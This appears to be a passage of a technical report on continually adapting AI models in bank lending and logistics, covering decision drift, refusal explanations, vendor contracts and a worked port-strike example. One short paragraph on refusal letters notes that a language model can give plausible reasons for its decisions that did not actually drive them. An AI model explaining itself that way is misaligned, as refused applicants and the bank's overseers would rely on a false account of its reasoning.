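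| | All 1,000 | Protected group, 200 | Everyone else, 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by A, refused by B | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Refused by A, approved by B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Decisions changed | 3.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Net fall in approval rate, in percentage points | 1.8 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 tests, so Friday's adapter is almost certainly stricter. A split of 15 to 15 would have produced the same 3% with no change in the approval rate. The bank therefore has to report the direction of the changes as well as their number.

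The group result is more worrying. If group membership made no difference, at least 12 of the 30 changes would be in this group only about 1% of the time. A bank that checked ten groups would have nearly a 10% chance of finding one such result by luck, so it should repeat the test on new applications. It should stop updates until that test is complete, because a six-point fall could affect many people in the meantime. American lenders generally aren't allowed to ask about race for loans other than mortgages, so they may have to estimate who belongs to some groups, which makes these comparisons less certain.

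A changed decision may be a better one. Because the applications are old, the bank knows what happened to the people it lent to. If it lent to all 24 people whom B would refuse, and 4% of its borrowers normally default, it would expect about one default among them. Six defaults would suggest that B had identified a real risk, while one would mean that B had turned away 23 borrowers who repaid. The bank learns less about the six people whom only B would approve, since it may never have lent to them. Old loans may also be a poor guide if the economy has changed.

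No value of D makes a model fair. A 3% difference that follows from a documented change in lending policy may be acceptable, while a 1% difference that nobody can explain and that falls mainly on one group may not be. Even a test that found no changed decisions would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of decisions change overall, and fewer than about 1.5% in the group of 200.

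The simplest remedy is to use one tested adapter for every applicant until the next release. If the bank wants to adapt more often, it can run the frozen model alongside the adapted one and send every application on which they disagree to a loan officer. At the 3% rate, that means about 15 files a day.

### Giving the real reasons for a refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, American lenders must be able to tell a refused applicant the specific main reasons, and those reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that the OCC's risk tiers depend partly on whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for notices to refused applicants. The OCC gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting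 as an example of the second.

If a model's weights change in use, a bank can unintentionally give an applicant a false reason for refusing her. Suppose the model refuses her on Tuesday, and on Friday the bank's software looks for the reason by changing one fact in her file at a time and checking whether the decision changes. The model's weights may have changed since Tuesday, so the reason the software finds may not be why she was refused.

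| Change to the file | Tuesday's adapter, which decided | Friday's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refused | Refused |
| Card debt falls from $9,000 to $4,000 | Approved | Refused |
| Two more years in the same job | Refused | Approved |

The true reason for the refusal was her card debt. If the software uses Friday's weights, the letter will give her short time in the job as the reason, and she may wait two years when she could have paid down the card. Both adapters led to a refusal, so a paired test that compared only decisions would have missed the problem.

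The explanation therefore has to come from the weights that produced the decision. The safest time to generate it is straight after the refusal, before the next update. If the model adapts to an application before answering, the software should restore the weights from just before that application and run each altered version of the application through the full process, including the update, because the alteration might have led to a different update. Sometimes no single change reverses a refusal, and the bank then has to change several facts together or measure how far each one moves the model's score.

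Asking the model why it refused a customer is a poor substitute for checking the altered files. A language model can give a plausible reason that had little influence on its decision, and an adapted model may have learned to explain its decisions differently without learning new criteria. The bank can treat the model's explanation as provisional and check it against those files.

An applicant may also challenge the decision later, and Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months. If the bank refuses 200 applications a day and stores an 84 MB adapter for each, it will need about 13 terabytes for that period. Updating once a day would reduce this to about 64 gigabytes, because all of a day's decisions would share an adapter. The bank could instead rebuild each adapter from a log, but then every explanation would depend on repeating the updates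 exactly.

A refusal is harder to explain when the frozen model would have approved the applicant, because the refusal then results from updates based on other people's data. The bank can truthfully say that her card debt was too high, but it may be unable to explain why the same debt was acceptable last week. A loan officer should review these cases before the bank sends the refusal letter.

If the bank discovers that its letters gave wrong reasons, it will have to do more than resolve a few complaints. According to The Legal 500, the OCC suggests that after an AI error, banks may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent check that the repairs are complete. The bank can do this only if it knows which adapter it used in each case.

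### When the vendor holds the weights

Many banks will rent a model whose weights they never see. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they say model risk management principles still apply. The bank should understand the vendor's model as far as it can, compare its outputs with outcomes, and validate any adjustments made for the bank's own use. These principles don't formally cover a vendor's generative model, but under the OCC's framework the bank remains accountable for AI that someone else hosts.

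National Law Review describes software vendors that build their products on another firm's model, which leaves the bank with no contract with the firm that controls the weights. A second article there warns that vendors may modify those underlying models without a matching change to the bank's contract. Steptoe recommends considering contract terms on notice of material changes, the use of the bank's data for training, and responsibility for losses.

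The contract should define "material change". If it means a new version number, a continually adapting model may never trigger it. The bank could instead send the vendor a fixed panel of 1,000 invented applications every week, and define a material change as more than ten decisions that differ from those of the last validated version. A model that would decide 0.5% of such applications differently would exceed ten in only about 1% of tests, while one that would decide 3% differently would almost always exceed it. The contract should also bar the vendor from training on the panel and require it to produce the reasons for each refusal at the time of the decision, since the bank cannot restore the old weights itself.

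The panel shows that something changed, but not what. If the vendor will not explain a change or restore the earlier version, the bank needs another way to make decisions. For credit decisions, that may be enough reason to insist on a version frozen for a fixed period, even if the vendor's other customers get continual updates.

### When many banks' models react to the same event

Every test so far covers a single bank. But a plant closure or a wave of payment fraud can affect many banks at once, and their models may all change in the same way in response. Suppose three lenders each refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, a good applicant who applies to all three has a 0.1% chance of being refused by all of them. If all three use the same model with the same updates, the chance is 10%.

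Frozen models from a single vendor can share errors in this way too. Separate adaptation might reduce these shared errors, because the models would gradually diverge as each bank's adapter learned from different customers. A large shared event counteracts this divergence by pushing all the adapters in the same direction on the same day.

Their reactions can also make the event worse. Suppose defaults rise by one percentage point, and banks' models respond by refusing more people who need to refinance. If those refusals cause another half a point of defaults, and each later round is half the size of the one before, the total rise is

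1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 points

If each round were as large as the one before, the series would not settle. Defaults take months to appear, which slows the loop when models learn only from repayments. Models that adapt to the wording of applications or to news could tighten lending much sooner, before anyone knew whether borrowers were in trouble. This argument describes a possible mechanism using invented numbers, and is not evidence that adaptation has caused such a spiral.

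Supervisors' guidance deals mainly with risk inside each bank. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies recommend that a bank assess risk across models that share data, assumptions or methods. The OCC says its framework does not imply that banks must add up their AI risks, but it mentions the dangers of depending on the same provider.

A bank can test how its own model's updates would change its lending in a crisis. It can let the model update on applications and news from an earlier crisis, then compare its approval rate with that of a frozen copy. It can also limit how far the approval rate may move in a week before a credit committee has to decide whether to tighten lending. But it cannot see whether its competitors' models would tighten at the same time. A supervisor could find out by having several banks run their models on the same invented crisis and comparing the results.

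Banks often want their fraud detection models to react in the same way, since a scam that one bank has stopped may move to the next. The danger is that many banks make the same mistake, such as blocking payments to the same honest shop within an hour. A bank can usually release a blocked payment soon after someone complains, so fraud detection is a better place than lending to try faster updates, provided that staff can override the model and the shop knows whom to call.

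## Using adaptation in logistics

Logistics is the easiest of the three sectors in which to try adaptation because a company can count a model's mistakes soon after the model makes them. A freight company usually knows within a day or two whether a truck arrived on time, while a lender may wait months to learn whether it should have approved a loan. However, most of the evidence comes from forecasting, routing and maintenance models, which work mainly with numbers, and little of it comes from language models.

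### Where language models fit in

Moving a container produces a lot of text, including bookings, packing lists, arrival notices and messages from drivers. A language model can extract dates and weights from these documents, suggest a customs code for the goods, or handle exceptions, which are events that disrupt a plan, such as a missed sailing. It can also act as a planning agent that takes a request in ordinary words, calls a forecasting program and a route planner, and turns their results into a plan.

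| Task | What changes over time | What could adapt | When the right answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading shipment messages | Abbreviations and forms | The language model's adapter | Within hours, if a clerk corrects the entry |
| Suggesting customs codes | Products, rulings and code lists | The documents the model looks up | Sometimes years later, in an audit |
| Handling exceptions | Causes and partners' procedures | Notes or examples in the prompt | Within hours or days |
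| Planning | Demand, traffic and closures | Mainly the forecasting and routing tools | Within hours or days |

A model that assigns customs codes does not get the quick feedback available elsewhere in logistics. Clearance is weak evidence that a code was right, because customs officers inspect only some shipments and can challenge a code long afterwards. A model that trained on every cleared declaration would learn to repeat its own undetected mistakes.

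A planning agent's answers can change even when its language model is frozen, if one of its tools has learned something. The operator therefore has to log the version of every tool. The language model can also adjust a tool without changing its own weights. In *CTRL* (2026), language-model agents compare recent data with earlier data and, if the shift passes a threshold, choose new values for a few settings, such as the size of the forecast's seasonal swing. The agents also record their reasons, so a planner can review the change and reverse it.

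### Forecasts that learn from results

Forecasters eventually receive the right answer without anyone having to label it. The usual design, as Jeon, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DBCM*, keeps the forecaster frozen and surrounds it with small correction modules:

ŷ = C_out(f(C_in(x)))

f is the frozen forecaster, x is the recent data and ŷ is the forecast. The software updates only C_in and C_out, as the real values come in.

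*Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of this kind with frozen models. The tests used five forecasters and six public datasets, covering electricity transformers, weather and exchange rates but not logistics. All three methods generally beat the frozen models, though often only slightly. The paper's own method reduced the mean squared error by 0.2% to 4.6% on hourly readings from one transformer, and by 2% to 11% on exchange rates at the longest forecast range tested.

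These methods learned from a forecast only after its whole period had passed, so the system had to wait four days to learn from a 96-hour forecast. Other methods, such as the one in *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), learn from the first few values as they arrive. But by then the company can also feed those values into a new forecast. Wang and colleagues found that the new forecast was generally more accurate than the old one revised by training on the same values. This is good evidence for giving a model fresh data as input before trying to train it on that data.

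Jeon and colleagues found that forecast errors in different series tend to rise and fall together. Thirty percent of the possible patterns explained about 93% of the variation in the errors, compared with the 33% to 43% expected if the errors had been unrelated. A single shared correction can therefore improve many forecasts. In logistics, this would help when snow slows every route, but a correction learned from a strike at one port could make estimates worse for ports that are still open.

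### Routing, maintenance and robots

Neural route planners usually train on artificial maps and can do badly on maps with a different layout. *Improving Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) transforms each new problem to look more like the training problems. With 100,000 stops grouped in clusters, this shortened the route from 277.4 to 123.9 units and increased computing time from 28 seconds to just over a minute. The starting version of the transformation gave a route of 124.9 units, so refining it shortened the route by less than 1%. Here too, changing the input provided most of the improvement a company might have hoped to get from changing the model.

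Tests of route planners often leave out the changes that matter in deliveries. *MixRoute* (2026) notes that earlier studies almost always drew customers' delivery windows from the same uniform pattern in training and testing. Its own suite has 179 shifted settings, which vary locations, demand, vehicle capacity and delivery windows. A company could build its test streams the same way.

In predictive maintenance, a model estimates when a machine will need repair. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested a method called ReCL on data from a high-volume machining process at Bosch, the German engineering company, and on streaming data from its machines. They designed it for factories that cannot keep their old data. ReCL reconstructs approximate training examples from the model's weights by searching for inputs x_i that satisfy

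θ ≈ Σ_i λ_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i)

θ is the weights, Φ is the network's output and each λ_i is a scaling factor. The next round of training mixes these reconstructed examples with new ones.

The team reports large gains on every dataset, including the Bosch data. An earlier version of the paper, by Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), had tested the method only on images, so the factory tests are an advance. But ReCL is added to other continual-learning methods, and improving on those methods does not show that continual learning beats ordinary retraining on stored data. The method also suggests a risk for companies that share a model, because if the model's owner can reconstruct old training data from the weights, a competitor with a copy might be able to do so too. The underlying theory covers a class of simpler networks that excludes ordinary language models, so neither the benefit nor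 the risk applies directly to them.

The forgetting that ReCL addresses also affects models used in transport. *Axle Sensor Fusion for Online Continual Wheel Fault Detection* (2026), a study of railway wheels, identifies it as a risk when a model retrains only on the newest data. The model in *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026), which predicts how long vehicle repairs will take, is designed to avoid it.

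Adapting a robot to new environments can make it worse at many earlier tasks. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) adapted simulated robots to five environments in turn. With LoRA, success rates fell by more than five percentage points on 34.7% of earlier tasks. With the paper's method, which stores each new lesson separately and leaves existing parameters unchanged, they fell that much on only 2.1%.

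### What carries over to language models

A company can learn little from forecasting results about how a language model's adapter will behave. For the shortest transformer forecasts, Wang and colleagues' method had 2,758 trainable numbers, while the illustrative adapter has about 42 million. Each value in a forecast also has its own measurable error, but if a language model reads an email, calls two tools and writes a plan, a late delivery doesn't show which step to correct.

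Models used in logistics can also forget old skills when their weights are updated. Saka's small language model, for example, became much worse at school mathematics after training on 30 facts. A freight company should therefore test every update on a stored set of old cases from both ordinary weeks and disruptions.

The best record of live use comes from a system that adapts through the information it retrieves. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a maintenance chatbot used for eight months on a Bosch production line. The chatbot retrieves past faults from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, which staff extend in response to feedback. By April 2026 it had given 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529 of them, and experts confirmed that 400 were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. The true error rate may be higher, because nobody checked the answers that users accepted.

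Gated updates also have some support from live use. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service model retrained on production cases. If it fully replaced the older model, it would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%. The paper compares each version with the older model only over the same period, because the mix of requests keeps changing. Freight companies need the same precaution, since any model released in the week a port reopens will probably look better than its predecessor did during the closure.

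### Fast outcomes and plans that spread

A company that makes 400 deliveries a day can compare each predicted time with the actual time without paying a reviewer. If 5% of its estimates normally miss by more than two hours, it will see about 20 such misses a day, and the number will usually vary between 11 and 29 by chance alone. A jump to 40 would be obvious on the first day. Real deliveries are less independent than this calculation assumes, because one traffic jam can delay 50 trucks.

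The company also can't learn from outcomes how the plans it rejected would have turned out. A wrong plan affects more than one delivery. Suppose a warehouse uses five pallets of parts an hour, and the model wrongly adds eight hours to the delivery time. The warehouse orders 40 extra pallets. Its supplier mistakes the larger order for rising demand and books more trucks, leaving another customer without one. When the model corrects its estimate, the warehouse orders 40 fewer pallets, and the supplier has to adjust again. Stock and vehicles have moved twice, even though sales of the final product didn't change.

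The freight company can reset its model in seconds, but its partners may have copied the wrong estimate into their own systems. It therefore needs a list of everyone who received each estimate so it can send them a correction.

### Contracts, customs duties and safety rules

Most logistics models go into use without a regulator's approval. A carrier's contract with a customer typically sets a service level, such as 95% of deliveries within a two-hour window, and leaves the carrier free to experiment with ways of meeting it. If the level is measured as a monthly average, it can hide several very bad days, so the customer may also want a daily minimum. The carrier's contract with its software vendor should settle who may switch learning on, how quickly the vendor must restore an earlier version, and who pays when a wrong estimate leaves trucks waiting. It should also bar the vendor from training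 one shared adapter on competing carriers' shipment data without their consent.

US customs law requires importers to use "reasonable care" when they classify and value goods, and using software does not transfer that duty to the vendor. In the European Union, the person who lodges a declaration is responsible for its accuracy. If an adapting model gave the same pump one code on Monday and another on Friday, the importer would have to explain both. It is safer to store an approved code for each product and have a specialist review any change. The next edition of the Harmonized System, the international list on which customs codes are based, takes effect on 1 January 2028, which leaves ample time to test an update before releasing it.

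Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on models that stay fixed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 machine-learning guidance covers models that are frozen at approval and excludes those that learn in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which are static, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and treats their assurance as separate problems. These documents concern aviation safety, so they would not stop an air-freight company from using an adapting model to answer customers, but they would be relevant to a model that decided how to distribute cargo weight in an aircraft.

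Many countries apply United Nations Regulation 156 to road vehicles. It requires manufacturers to manage software updates and check whether each one affects functions that a regulator has approved. A gated update fits this process, but if a truck changed the weights of its driving model on the road, the change would take effect without the check.

Warehouse machines in the European Union come under a new Machinery Regulation from January 2027. It requires an outside assessment when machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. Such a machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, calls for version control and regression testing when learning changes a model's parameters. The practical solution is to let the model that chooses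 which shelf a robot visits next adapt, but freeze the separate system that stops the robot when someone steps in front of it.

### A port strike, day by day

In this invented example, an assistant reads booking messages and estimates how long trucks will take to deliver containers from a port. A delivery normally takes 10 hours. A strike closes the port for two weeks, so trucks collect from another port and deliveries take 18 hours. On day 15 the port reopens, and deliveries immediately take 10 hours again.

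The company compares three systems. The continually adapting model learns from each day's deliveries and corrects half of its remaining error by the next morning. The gated model gets a new version on days 8, 15 and 22, trained and tested on the previous week's deliveries. The frozen model looks up the port's status and the distance from the other port, so it adds seven of the eight extra hours and misses only the hour caused by the longer queue. The table shows the error in hours. A minus sign means the estimate was too short.

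| Day | Actual time | Continual adaptation | Weekly gated update | Frozen model with live port data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −8 | −8 | −1 |
| 2 | 18 | −4 | −8 | −1 |
| 3 | 18 | −2 | −8 | −1 |
| 4 | 18 | −1 | −8 | −1 |
| 5 to 7 | 18 | −0.5 to −0.1 | −8 | −1 |
| 8 to 14 | 18 | About 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 15 | 10 | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| 16 | 10 | +4 | +8 | 0 |
| 17 | 10 | +2 | +8 | 0 |
| 18 | 10 | +1 | +8 | 0 |
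| 19 to 21 | 10 | +0.5 to +0.1 | +8 | 0 |
| 22 | 10 | About 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Daily errors added up, ignoring signs | | 32 | 112 | 14 |
| Days wrong by more than two hours | | 4 | 14 | 0 |

On day 15, the continually adapting model is as wrong as it was when the strike began, because it has adapted to the strike's delays and still predicts them. Trucks arrive eight hours before the warehouses expect them, perhaps in the middle of the night. The model recovers within a few days, but by then its customers have changed shifts and orders.

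The weekly update does no better overall than a frozen model with no port data, because both would be eight hours wrong for 14 days. The update only moves half of the errors from the second week of the strike to the week after it. The version released on day 15 would have passed its tests perfectly, because all its test cases came from the strike. Adding cases from ordinary weeks would have exposed the problem but also blocked the useful version released on day 8.

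Better training cannot resolve this conflict, because the booking messages look the same whether the port is open or closed, and no fixed set of weights can turn the same message into both 10 hours and 18 hours. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) tests a similar case with a language model that manages computing resources. The wording of a request stays the same while the right answer changes, so the model has to work out the change from the accompanying data. The freight company should therefore include the port's status in every training example and every query. An updated model could then learn how a closure affects delivery times without forgetting the delivery times when the port is open.

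The frozen model's advantage depends on a timely and accurate feed. If the feed reported both the closure and the reopening one day late, the frozen model's total error would rise from 14 hours to 28, still slightly below the continual model's 32. A two-day delay would raise it to 42 hours. Late information also affects the continual model, whose total error would rise from 32 hours to 80 if each delivery's result took three more days to reach it.

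Continual adaptation works least well in short disruptions. In a three-day closure, a frozen model with no port data would accumulate 24 hours of error, while a continually adapting model would accumulate 28, because half of its error would come after the port reopened. In closures of four days or more, the adapting model would do better. The company cannot know at the start of a strike how long it will last, so it should test its update rule on closures of different lengths.

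It also has to choose the right measure for its alarms. Over the 22 days, the adapting model's average error is almost zero because its underestimates and overestimates cancel out. The weekly model's average is exactly zero. The frozen model with live data would rank last by this measure, even though it is never more than an hour wrong.
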